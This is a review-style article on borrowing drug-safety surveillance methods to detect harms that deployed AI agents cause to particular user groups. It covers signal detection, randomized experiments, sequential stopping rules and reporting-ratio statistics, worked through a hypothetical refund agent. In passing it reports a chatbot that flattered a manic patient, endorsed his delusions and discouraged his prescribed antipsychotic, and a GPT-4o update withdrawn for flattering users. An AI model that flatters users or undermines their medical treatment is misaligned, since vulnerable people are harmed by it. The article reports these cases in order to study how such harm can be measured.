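# Detecting harms to particular groups of users after AI agents are deployed: what drug safety surveillance can contribute

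## How drug safety surveillance works and how an AI agent differs from a drug

Drug safety surveillance, or pharmacovigilance, monitors medicines for harm after a regulator has approved them. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005) adopts the World Health Organization's definition, which covers "the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of adverse effects". Regulators rely mainly on reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and on hospital, pharmacy and insurance records, from which analysts can work out who took which medicine and what happened to them afterwards.

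AI agents, programs that act on behalf of a person or a company, raise a similar problem. Developers test an agent before release and then track a few averages, which can look normal even when one group of users fares much worse. Since 2021 a few researchers, most of them in medicine, have proposed using drug safety methods to find such harms. How much they can borrow from those methods depends on how closely an agent resembles a drug.

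### Why approval does not settle the question of safety

Companies must test a new medicine on people before they may sell it, but they test it on few. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023, and counts the people who had received at least one dose of each before approval. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. About half of the medicines had been given to fewer than 1,000 people. The yearly median fell from roughly 1,900 in 2011 and has mostly stayed below 900 since 2017.

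Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000. In a study of 1,787 patients, the chance that no one has the reaction is 0.999 to the power 1,787, or 17%. The most likely result is one or two cases, which would prove very little if the reaction were a heart attack, for example. Harms to small groups are much easier to miss. A group that makes up 5% of the same study has only 89 patients, and even a reaction ten times as common, affecting one in 100 of them, has a 41% chance of not appearing.

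Many groups do not even get their 5%. The FDA guidance asks manufacturers to state which populations they have barely studied, and lists children, the elderly, pregnant women, people with liver or kidney disease and people of different ethnic origins among the candidates. Trials also tend to be short. *Assessing short-term risk of ischemic stroke in relation to all prescribed medications* describes the best-known failure, the painkiller rofecoxib. The FDA approved it in 1999 and it became a best-seller worldwide. Only later, larger trials showed that it raised the risk of heart disease, and it then left the market.

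Ixchiq, a recent vaccine against the mosquito-borne viral disease chikungunya, is a cleaner example of a concern about one group. According to the *PRAC assessment report on temporary measures*, by the safety committee (PRAC) of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the evidence at authorisation came from 3,610 adults, and people had received an estimated 43,400 doses by the end of April 2025. The studies had mainly enrolled people under 65. That May, EMA (2025) announced a review after learning of 17 serious adverse events worldwide, two of them fatal, in people aged 62 to 89. Many of these patients had other illnesses and nobody had yet established the cause, but EMA barred the vaccine for people aged 65 and over during the review. In July it lifted the age limit and instead advised, for all ages, giving the vaccine only where the risk of infection is significant. Seventeen events in 43,400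 doses is about one in 2,550, but calculating the rate among older people would require knowing how many of those doses they received, which the total does not show.

### From signal to action

The central concept in drug safety surveillance is the signal, a statistical pattern suggesting that a product may cause a harm, strong enough to investigate but not proof. The official European definition, in EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), is somewhat broader. A striking case in the literature can also count, and the definition covers new aspects of a known harm, such as a change in its distribution by sex, age or country. A known side effect that turns out to fall mainly on one group is therefore also a signal.

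European regulators take a signal through six steps. The first is detection, usually by screening a database of reports for disproportionality, meaning that a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of all other reports. Whoever found the signal then validates it by checking that the supporting documents justify further analysis. A lead assessor confirms it, and PRAC sets its priority, assesses the evidence and recommends what to do. If the committee needs more data from the manufacturer, the manufacturer usually has two months to reply, and the committee usually has 60 days to assess the reply. The outcome may be a new warning in the leaflet, a letter to doctors, a full safety study, or only routine monitoring.

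Most potential signals are closed before they reach the committee. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) states that the European database of suspected side effects received 1,765,581 reports that year, including follow-ups, on about 1.13 million individual cases. EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. They closed 894 and sent 33 to the committee, while most of the rest stayed open or under monitoring. National regulators contributed another 27. Of those 60, 26 had led to changes in the product information by the end of the year. The statistics are a first filter, followed by a good deal of expert review, so a company that adopted only the statistics would still have most of the work to do.

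Much of that work goes into establishing whether the drug caused the reaction. Investigators can use health records to compare people who took the drug with similar people who did not. For a single patient, the doctor can do a simpler check by stopping the drug to see whether the reaction goes away (dechallenge), and sometimes giving it again to see whether it comes back (rechallenge). *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) describes this check among the practices it proposes carrying over to AI.

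Drug safety surveillance uses two kinds of data with opposite strengths. One is the harm report, which a person submits because they believe a specific product harmed them or someone else. The FDA has been processing about 6 million reports a year across everything it regulates, from medicines to animal food, and in March 2026 it began to merge seven separate databases into one. Reports can reveal a harm that no analyst thought to look for, but they don't show how many people used the product. A hundred reports could mean a hundred victims among a thousand users or among ten million, and people who never report are missing from the data.

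Active surveillance means analyzing routinely collected records on everyone exposed to a drug, without waiting for reports of harm. A 2007 law required the FDA to set up such a system, and the Sentinel Initiative now covers 128.7 million people whose insurance and health records are still being updated. Analysts can count both the people who took a drug and had a stroke and those who took it and did not, so they can calculate a rate. But the system misses harms that nobody records, and a week of dizziness at home, unlike a hospital stay, usually goes unrecorded.

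### Agents, groups and the refund example

An AI agent is software, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as looking things up, running other programs, sending messages and moving money. The personal agents that companies offered to consumers in 2026 answer email, browse the web and make purchases through accounts that the user connects to them. Other agents work for businesses and decide requests from the public. Both kinds can cause harm through what they do, such as making a wrong payment or cancelling a booking, as well as through what they write. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) argues for this reason that oversight must cover the actions people delegate to a model as well as its outputs.

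Exposure means how many people used a given version of the agent, how much they used it, and for what. It is the denominator of any harm rate. A subgroup is a set of users defined by recorded traits or behaviour, such as language, age, experience or device. An outcome metric measures what happened to users, such as money lost, grades or hospital visits. A business metric is a figure the company tracks for commercial reasons, such as refunds, retention or ratings, and it may or may not be a proxy for harm.

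In a hypothetical case, an agent handles refund requests from 2,000,000 customers a month, 5% of whom write in a second language. It wrongly refuses 1.0% of customers in every group. Then an update raises that rate to 1.5% among second-language writers and leaves it unchanged for everyone else.

| | Customers a month | Wrongful refusals before | Wrongful refusals after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
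| Second-language writers | 100,000 | 1,000 (1.0%) | 1,500 (1.5%) | +50% |
| Everyone else | 1,900,000 | 19,000 (1.0%) | 19,000 (1.0%) | 0 |
| All customers | 2,000,000 | 20,000 (1.000%) | 20,500 (1.025%) | +2.5% |

Five hundred more people a month lose money they were owed, and the overall rate moves from 1.000% to 1.025%. The relative change in the total equals the group's share of all wrongful refusals before the update multiplied by the relative increase inside the group, which here is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. If the overall rate ordinarily varies by 5% from month to month, the number of wrongful refusals rises or falls by about 1,000, so an extra 500 would not stand out. The group's rate would have to double to move the total by 5%. Even if the group's starting rate were 2%, it would account for 9.5% of wrongful refusals, and the same 50% rise would lift the total by 4.8%, still within the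 ordinary variation.

Having more customers would not solve this problem. Chance moves a count of 20,000 by only about 140 (one standard deviation), so most of a 5% swing must come from real changes, such as the season, a faulty product line, or a shift in the user mix (the proportions of different users and tasks). Those changes would be just as large in percentage terms with ten times the traffic. Looking at the group separately does help. Chance moves the group's count by about 31 cases, and even if the group's rate also swings by 5% a month, a 50% rise is ten times as large.

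To fill in the table, somebody must have recorded which customers write in a second language and must know which refusals were wrongful. In the agent's own log, a wrongful refusal looks much like a correct one. The business metric is of little use, because wrongful refusals slightly reduce the money paid out in refunds, which a finance department may well read as an improvement.

### Where the comparison strains

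Several concepts from drug safety have direct counterparts for AI agents. The drug corresponds to a model version, the dose to the amount of use, the patient to the user, and the side effect to the harm. In the refund case, the update is the new drug, and second-language writers are like patients who were barely represented in the trials. Someone whose personal agent handles their mail all day has a higher dose than someone who uses it once a month. A harm that increases with use is stronger evidence that the agent is the cause than a harm that does not.

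The first problem is that agents change after release. A drug's molecule stays the same, but a developer can alter an agent's model, instructions or tools on any day without telling anyone. *Agentic AI in medicine* warns that performance can drift with each such change. The count of users exposed also restarts at zero with each version. If the refund company shipped an update every week, each version would still handle some 25,000 second-language writers, and about 125 extra refusals on a base of 250 would be easy to detect. For a group that makes up 0.1% of customers, the same week would bring a rise from 5 cases to 7 or 8, which is too small to distinguish from chance. By the end of the European timetable, which allows two months for data plus 60 days for assessment, the company would have shipped about seventeen more versions.

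A drug is also the same substance in every patient, even though patients' bodies process it differently, whereas one version of an agent behaves differently for each user because it responds to their wording, their history and the accounts they have connected. Balendran and colleagues point out that the performance of clinical AI depends on the workplace and the other computer systems around it far more than a drug's does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent's surroundings can change unpredictably during a session. Recording that someone used version 7 of an agent therefore describes their exposure much less precisely than recording that a patient took 20 milligrams of a drug daily.

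The FDA codes every adverse event in terms from MedDRA, a medical dictionary that regulators share internationally, so that reports from two doctors who describe the same rash differently are counted together. No equally established dictionary exists for harms from agents. One customer might complain that the agent "didn't understand me", while others report a policy error, a rude bot or a missing payment. The same fault may have caused all four complaints, but an analyst who files them under four headings will find no excess under any of them.

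The hardest difference to deal with is probably who holds the evidence. When a drug injures someone, the evidence ends up with hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, which did not make the drug. When an agent injures someone, nearly all the evidence is held by the company that runs the agent or the developer that supplies the model, and these firms stand to lose from a finding of harm. Data silos may limit monitoring even among willing organisations, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that the periodic reports required under European law would let a regulator keep track of agents whose risks appear only in use and keep changing.

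A company that wants to detect harms from its AI agent can do some things far more easily than a drug regulator. It logs every session, so it knows its users' exposure exactly, while a regulator has to estimate how many people took a drug. Balendran and colleagues caution, however, that automatic logs are hard to interpret and often lack the context in which an error occurred. The company can also give a new version to a random half of its users and the old one to the rest, which regulators can seldom arrange once a medicine is on sale. And it can restore the previous version for everyone within minutes, which is like a dechallenge (stopping a drug to see whether the reaction ends) for the whole population at once.

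The refund company can also treat the same case twice, which no doctor can do. It could send last month's refused requests through the old version of the agent, or rewrite them in fluent prose and submit them again to the new one. Since an agent's answers vary from run to run, the company would have to repeat each request several times, but a consistent difference would be fairly direct evidence that the update, or the language of the requests, was responsible. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, on a system for detecting bowel disease, recommends writing down the alert thresholds and rollback criteria before deployment. That seems wise, since a team can easily explain away a bad figure afterwards.

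### Algorithmovigilance

In clinical AI, this transfer of methods is called "algorithmovigilance". Balendran and colleagues trace the term to Embi, who proposed it in 2021 for the adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare and whose title included both equity and effectiveness. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* summarises current usage as covering subgroup performance, complaints and the unintended exclusion of patients. Balendran and colleagues examined five drug safety practices that AI could adopt: evaluation after approval, case reporting, standard vocabularies, causality assessment and the publication of known harms. They did not include the screening statistics used to detect signals in large numbers of reports.

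Algorithmovigilance is discussed far more than it is practised. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for empirical work on clinical AI after the development stage. Of 1,214 records, 18 studies were included, and only a small share of those observed a system in live use. Most of the 18 came from rich countries, and many concerned radiology. The paper concludes that the evidence behind algorithmovigilance "remains thin" and that much of the remaining literature is conceptual. The radiology group described in *State of the AI* formed in 2019 to bring algorithms into the clinic and began monitoring them in earnest in the spring of 2024.

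The findings in the 18 studies do support the arithmetic of the refund example. El Arab and colleagues cite work by Kore and others in which patient data shifted in clinically meaningful ways while aggregate performance barely changed. In another study, false alarms from an imaging tool varied with the make of the scanner, a grouping few people would have thought to define in advance. A third showed that a successful model can seem to get worse because doctors act on its warnings and prevent the events it predicted, which makes its predictions look like errors. In one reassuring case, a system for blood cultures performed steadily while the clinical setting changed.

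El Arab and colleagues found no prospective trial of monitoring itself, so their review offers no evidence that one way of monitoring a clinical AI protects patients better than another. All the language model studies they included tested the models before deployment. They also left out non-clinical systems and did not systematically search vendors' documents, so the review would have missed even an excellent internal programme for monitoring a company's refund agent.

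## Randomized experiments: groups harmed behind a good or neutral average

Outside medicine, companies and economists have run randomized experiments on people who use AI, and a few of these experiments compared the effects on different groups. In a randomized experiment, chance decides who gets which version of a product. The two sets of people, called arms, then differ on average only in the version they got, so if their outcomes differ by more than luck would explain, the version is the cause. Harm reports and logs can rarely show what caused a harm. Online companies routinely run randomized experiments, which they call A/B tests. *Examining User Heterogeneity in Digital Experiments* (Somanchi, Abbasi and colleagues, 2023) reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Tencent each ran well over 10,000 a year.

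### Worse deals that went unnoticed

The most direct evidence on agents comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees and gave each of them $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each then got an agent that negotiated with the other agents without checking back. Anthropic ran four parallel markets with the same people. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees exchanged real goods based on the deals in one all-Opus market, and learned only at the end which market counted.

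Anthropic compared each person's results across the two mixed markets. People completed 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku (p = 0.001, meaning that if the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand experiments). The median price was $12, and the same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was selling it and $2.45 less when Opus was buying it. One person sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

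A company that tracked only satisfaction would have found nothing wrong. Participants afterwards rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, compared with 4.06 for Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

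The participants were few and self-selected, and all worked for an AI developer. The survey could also have missed a modest preference for Opus, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer it for the result to be statistically significant. Anthropic acknowledges that the price gaps may be somewhat overstated, because prices exist only for completed deals. More importantly for detecting harmed groups, the people who lost out had nothing in common except the model they were randomly assigned. The experiment is good evidence that people can do worse without noticing, but it did not test whether a single version of an agent serves some kinds of users worse than others.

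### Who lost in Kenya, at Alibaba and in Texas

A trial in Kenya did find a harmed group with a shared trait. In 2023 Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small business owners. They gave a random 322 an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that answered business questions over WhatsApp, and gave the other 318 written business guides. In the final paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2026), they could not detect any average effect on revenue and profit. But businesses that had performed below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while the stronger half may have done over 15% better.

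The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.09 after a correction for testing several effects at once. According to Otis and colleagues' 2024 working paper, the researchers had also planned the comparison by past performance in advance, and 622 of the 640 owners completed every follow-up survey. The main weakness is that the owners reported their own revenue and profit. The effect did not differ significantly between men and women, or between frequent ChatGPT users and others, so a check limited to those two traits would probably have missed the harm.

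The two halves asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches, weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. A reviewer grading the quality of the assistant's answers would have found little difference between the groups.

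Alibaba's experiment is closer to the refund example because it involved online shoppers with problems such as returns, refunds and late deliveries. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed the experiment, which ran for four weeks in early 2024 with 5,940 human customer service workers, all in their first year. Alibaba randomly chose 2,895 of them to receive an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. On average, the assistant sped up service slightly and raised ratings, but did not detectably change how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. The researchers then divided the workers into fifths by their ratings before the experiment.

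| Workers, by earlier rating | Change in rating (1 to 5) | Change in share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | Change in repeat contacts within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.042 | −1.2 points | none detected |
| Lowest fifth | +0.812 | −21.5 points | none detected |
| Second fifth | +0.185 | −5.1 points | none detected |
| Middle fifth | +0.076 | −2.1 points | none detected |
| Fourth fifth | none detected | none detected | none detected |
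| Highest fifth | −0.283 | +7.0 points | +0.9 points |

(The five changes in rating do not average out to 0.042, presumably because some workers contributed more days with ratings than others.)

Customers of the best workers got worse service. They gave lower ratings and more of them had to make contact again, although the rise of 0.9 points is small compared with the 38% of all chats that led to a repeat contact. The likely cause is that the best workers, when they used the assistant, spent more time in their other open chats and answered more slowly, but Ni and colleagues treat this mechanism as plausible, not proven. They found little sign that these workers had received worse suggestions or relied on the assistant more, and the best workers used it about half as often as the weakest.

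*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) provides weaker evidence of harm. The researchers asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to spend three days learning how language models work. One arm could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT arm scored 0.56 out of 1 on the final test, and the other arm scored 0.48. Skill in prompting a model and checking its answers predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Unskilled beginners gained much less than skilled ones.

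Anand and Idan report "limited or even negative marginal returns" for students with low skill in their abstract, but their detailed results show smaller gains and no group that clearly ended up worse off. Twenty students left the arm without ChatGPT and nine left the arm with it, so the students who remained in the two arms may no longer have been comparable. It is also unclear how skill was measured, because the paper describes the measure as self-assessed in one place and as inferred from behaviour in another.

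The Kenyan and Texan results may have occurred because people who are worse at judging AI output are more likely to act on its mistakes. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) call the work of checking AI output the "judgement burden". They studied a university course in which a tutor did this checking before students saw the material. About three-quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of the marks. The study was not randomized, and students may have shifted revision time towards the half of the course that had the new material. The explanation fits the Kenyan results well, but not those from Alibaba, where the decline was among the strongest workers. A company that checks only the groups it already considers vulnerable could therefore easily miss a group that its product harms.

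In the Kenya, Alibaba and Texas experiments, a person decided what to do with each suggestion. A refund agent that decides requests itself removes that step, so we can't infer from these experiments how large the differences between groups would be for such an agent. The experiments do show that researchers can find such differences in a randomized experiment when they look for them.

### Finding a known group in an A/B test

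Suppose the refund company tests its update on a random half of customers, and knows which customers write in a second language and which refusals were wrongful. The simplest analysis compares second-language customers who got the update with those who didn't. Their rates of wrongful refusal differ by half a percentage point, which is the effect of the update on this group.

The company should then test the interaction, which is the difference between the update's effect on the group and its effect on everyone else. This test takes account of the uncertainty in both effects. Analysts often skip it and, when they find a significant effect in one group but not in another, conclude that the groups responded differently, even though the second group may have been too small for a clear result.

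How many customers does all this take? The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. That means an 80% chance of detecting the harm if it is real and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power.

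| Comparison | Rates | Needed in each arm | Time needed at 2,000,000 customers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language writers only | 1.0% and 1.5% | about 7,700 group members, found among 155,000 customers | about 5 days |
| All customers | 1.000% and 1.025% | about 2.5 million customers | about 2.5 months |

Looking inside the group needs about one-sixteenth as many customers as averaging over everyone. Averaging makes the effect 20 times smaller, and because the formula squares the difference between the rates, this multiplies the required number by about 400. But averaging counts every customer instead of one in 20, which cuts the increase to about 20 times. The final ratio is about 16 because wrongful refusals are rarer among customers as a whole, so their count varies a little less.

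Here the interaction test needs about 8,100 group members in each arm instead of 7,700. The increase is small because there are so many other customers that their effect is known almost exactly. In a study like the Kenyan one, which compares two subgroups of equal size, the margin of error for the interaction is twice that for the average effect.

These figures assume one test of one group. A company that tests 50 groups at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms even when the update harms nobody, so it has to correct for the number of tests. Small groups also take much longer to test. If second-language writers made up only 0.1% of customers, the company would need almost eight months of traffic to find 7,700 of them for each arm, and weekly updates would have replaced the version under test long before then.

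### When nobody knows which group to check

The company may never have recorded which customers write in a second language, or may not have thought of language at all. It can then use causal machine learning to search the traits it did record for combinations that predict a different effect. One popular method, the causal forest, builds a decision tree that divides users by traits such as device, country or message length, choosing the divisions where the effect of the update differs most. It repeats this on many random samples of the data and averages the trees to estimate the effect on each user from the results of similar users. Language might show up indirectly, perhaps as a cluster of users who send short messages from phones set to another language.

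Somanchi and colleagues applied a related method to 27 experiments at a large online marketplace, covering 1.76 billion sessions. In each experiment, they tested whether the effect on conversion (broadly, whether a visit led to a purchase) differed by each of 18 user traits. Their best-known figure, that effects differ between users in 10% to 20% of experiments, applies to one trait at a time. Age, for example, might matter in three or four of the 27 experiments and the user's level of activity in a different four. About 14% of all pairings of a trait with an experiment were significant. Since chance alone would make about 5% significant at the level they used, perhaps a third of these findings are false.

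The figure also doesn't measure how often groups were harmed, because a significant difference may only mean that one group gained less than another, and a purchase is a business metric. Beginners responded differently from other users in over 40% of the experiments on search, far more often than one would expect from the overall figure, so experience with the product is a sensible trait to check when monitoring an agent.

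Since that 2023 study, companies have applied this kind of analysis on a very large scale, though mostly for commercial purposes. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes a system at Snap that uses experiments on hundreds of millions of Snapchat users to estimate how effects differ among them, in order to choose which ads they see. A company with such a system could presumably also use it to look for harm, if it had an outcome metric for harm.

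Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) showed in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that averaging a model's estimates of individual effects over a group does not in general give the true effect on that group, even if the model is correctly specified and the data come from a randomized experiment. It seems safer to use the model only to choose which group to examine, and then to compare the experiment's two arms directly within that group, using data that were not used to fit the model.

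Fresh data matter because a search through enough traits will always turn up some difference. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) gives a medical example, in which Van Vogt and others reanalysed a trial of two drugs for septic shock in 408 patients. The trial had shown no significant average effect on survival. A causal forest divided the patients by blood potassium level, and the estimated effect differed considerably between the resulting groups. Other methods also picked out potassium, but they all used the same 408 patients, and the forest's own test of the difference was not significant (p = 0.124). Van Vogt and colleagues treated the finding as a hypothesis to test elsewhere, and in drug safety terms it would be at most a signal.

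### Stopping early when only some people are harmed

Companies and medical researchers check results while an experiment is still running so that they can stop it if the new version does harm. Each check adds a chance of a false alarm, so they use sequential tests, which keep the stated false alarm rate even when analysts check the results repeatedly. But they usually apply these tests to all participants together.

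Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, simulated a trial with 2,000 participants and one check at the halfway point. When the treatment harmed 10% of participants and left the rest unaffected, a standard test stopped the trial less than 20% of the time, even for a harm as large as one standard deviation of the outcome. Averaged over everyone, that harm is a tenth of a standard deviation. At the halfway point this is about 1.6 standard errors, and the test required 2.37 to stop the trial. Within the harmed group alone, the same data would show a harm of about five standard errors.

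Their solution, called CLASH (Causal Latent Analysis for Stopping Heterogeneously), works in two stages and does not require anyone to name the group. It first uses causal machine learning to estimate the effect of the treatment on each participant, with a margin of error, and turns the result into a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = 1 − Φ((δ − estimated effect) / standard error)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and δ is the smallest harm the experimenters care about. Each participant's weight is roughly the probability that the treatment harms them by more than δ. CLASH then runs an ordinary sequential test in which each participant counts in proportion to their weight.

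In the refund example, let δ be 0.1 percentage points. Suppose the recorded traits identify second-language writers perfectly, and the model estimates a harm of 0.5 points for them, with a standard error of 0.2, which gives them a weight of 0.98. For everyone else it estimates no harm, with a standard error of 0.05, which gives them a weight of 0.02. Second-language writers then make up about 69% of the weighted sample instead of 5%, and the measured harm is about 0.35 points instead of 0.025.

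Participants who had bad luck on the new version could raise their own weights, making it look as though a group was harmed when none was. CLASH avoids this by leaving each participant's outcome out of the data used to estimate their own effect. Adam and colleagues prove that with large enough samples, the method finds a harmed group more reliably than the standard approach, and unnecessary stops become rare when no group is harmed. The proof is less informative about small samples, and the method can't help if none of the recorded traits is related to the harm. For example, it can't find the second-language writers if the company knows only its customers' order numbers.

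*GAAVI* (2026), which cites CLASH, concerns estimates of how an average outcome varies with people's characteristics, and these estimates remain valid however often an analyst checks them. In medicine, *Adaptively Combining Randomized and External Control Data Using a Mixture Prior* (2026) describes a trial design that can stop recruiting patients from one group once it is clear which treatment is better for them, while continuing to recruit from the others. Researchers must define the groups beforehand. A software company can similarly return second-language writers to the old version and keep the update for everyone else. Adam and colleagues stress that such a decision involves ethical judgement as well as statistics, because stopping an experiment to protect one group may deprive another of a benefit.

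*Beyond ATE* (2025) discusses adaptive experiments, which move participants towards the better version as results come in instead of keeping an even split. This protects people during the test but usually leaves less data on the version that performed badly. If the company moves everyone according to the overall average, it may even move a minority towards the version that harms them.

### What an A/B test is likely to miss

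Most of these experiments were short. The students in Texas studied for three days, Project Deal lasted a week and Alibaba's experiment lasted four weeks. Use of Alibaba's assistant was still rising when the experiment ended, and the company gave it to all its workers the next day, which left no comparison group for studying later effects. Experiments this short would not detect a harm that takes months to develop, such as customers losing trust and no longer asking for refunds they are owed.

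The refund company could keep 5% of customers on the old version after the launch. Each month, about 5,000 second-language writers would then use the old version and 95,000 the new one, enough to detect the rise from 1.0% to 1.5% within a month roughly nine times out of ten. But somebody would have to maintain the old version, and if the update is an improvement for most people, the 5% would go without it.

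Comparing the arms assumes that one person's version does not affect another person's outcome. Spillover between users breaks this assumption when agents deal with one another, as in a market. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. Part of what Opus users gained came from Haiku users, so the gap between the arms overstates what people would gain if everyone switched to Opus. A refund agent creates fewer links between users, but customers refused by the new version may overload a phone line that both arms share and make the old version look worse too.

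A/B tests soon become impractical as harms get rarer. Suppose an agent causes a serious loss, such as emptying a bank account, for one user in 100,000, and an update raises that rate by half among second-language writers. Detecting the rise would take about 7.8 million group members in each arm. The refund company, with 100,000 group members a month, would need 13 years. For harms like this, investigating single cases in detail is more promising than an A/B test.

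Finally, an experiment detects only the harms it measures, and many companies measure user satisfaction. Project Deal's participants thought their worse deals were fair. At Alibaba, the average rating rose while the share of customers who had to come back did not change, and customers rated only about 15% of chats. Users may even prefer a harmful version, as OpenAI found in 2025 with an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered them, which it withdrew. Asking second-language writers how satisfied they were would not settle the refund case either, since some of them would not know that the company owed them money. The company would do better to have staff re-examine a sample of refusals from both arms without knowing which version made each decision.

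## Single cases and counts of harm reports

An experiment is unlikely to detect a harm that affects one user in 100,000, but that user, or their doctor, may notice it. Doctors have long used case reports, which describe a single patient in detail, to warn each other of side effects. Case reports of harms involving AI have begun to appear.

### One patient and his transcript

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department after a week of strange behaviour that began when he took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Since then he had slept about five hours in six nights and spent long stretches talking to ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. He believed his brain had been rewired and perfected.

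The man gave his doctors a transcript, which most earlier news accounts of such cases had lacked. The chatbot had offered some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But it mostly endorsed his grandiose beliefs, played down the possibility that he was manic, and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He declined the drug, citing the chatbot's advice.

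Shah and Morrin think recreational drugs were the more likely cause of the psychosis and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The patient's recovery doesn't settle the question, because several things changed at once. The hospital barred him from using ChatGPT, much as a doctor stops a suspect drug in a dechallenge, but he also received olanzapine, sleeping pills and therapy, and he was no longer taking recreational drugs. There is better evidence that the chatbot contributed to a narrower harm, his refusal of treatment, because its advice is in the transcript and he gave it as a reason. But he refused olanzapine again weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his use of chatbots, so he might have refused it the first time without the advice.

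The case suggests that chatbots may be especially harmful to people who are becoming manic or psychotic, but it gives no rate. Shah and Morrin cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Among that many people, some would have a psychotic episode during long conversations with ChatGPT even if it had no effect on them. One case also can't show how many people in the same state received good advice. The man later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested he speak to a doctor. Shah and Morrin call for studies of whole populations.

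A single case is much stronger evidence when the harm rarely has any other cause. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, mention torsade de pointes, a rare and dangerous heart rhythm disturbance that is often due to a drug. A single case would also be strong evidence if an agent sent a customer's savings to the wrong account, because its log would show the transfer. In the refund example, staff could easily establish that the agent had wrongly refused one second-language writer. But the agent wrongly refuses customers of every kind, so only comparing many cases could show that the update had made things worse for this group.

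### Comparing reports with other reports

Harm reports don't show how many people used a product, so analysts look for disproportionality, meaning that a harm makes up a larger share of one product's or group's reports than of all the others. Drug regulators sort the reports into a two-by-two table, with rows for the drug in question and all other drugs, and columns for the suspected side effect and all other side effects. The refund company has only one agent, so its rows are groups of customers.

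Suppose the company receives 10,000 harm reports in the month after the update, and that second-language writers report every kind of problem 60% as often as other customers.

| | Reports about refusals | Reports about anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language writers | a = 24 | b = 290 | 314 |
| Everyone else | c = 516 | d = 9,170 | 9,686 |
| All customers | 540 | 9,460 | 10,000 |

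Reports per customer would be misleading here. For every 100,000 customers, the group sends 24 reports about refusals and everyone else sends 27, so the group looks slightly better off, even though the agent wrongly refuses its members 50% more often.

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of each row's reports that concern refusals:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 7.6% / 5.3% = 1.43

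The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares refusals with the other problems in each row:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (24 / 290) / (516 / 9,170) = 1.47

The information component (IC) compares the number of reports in the first cell with the number one would expect if group and problem were unrelated. The group sends 3.14% of all reports, so one would expect it to send 3.14% of the 540 reports about refusals, or 17.0. In the version used in *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, the formula is

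IC = log₂ [(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂ (24.5 / 17.5) = 0.49

An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, and an IC of 1 means about twice as many.

The odds ratio is close to the true increase of 50% because the group's general reluctance to report cancels out. If the group reports everything 0.6 times as often, a and b shrink by the same factor and a / b stays the same. The reluctance also cancels out in the PRR, but the PRR is slightly lower because its denominator includes the refusals.

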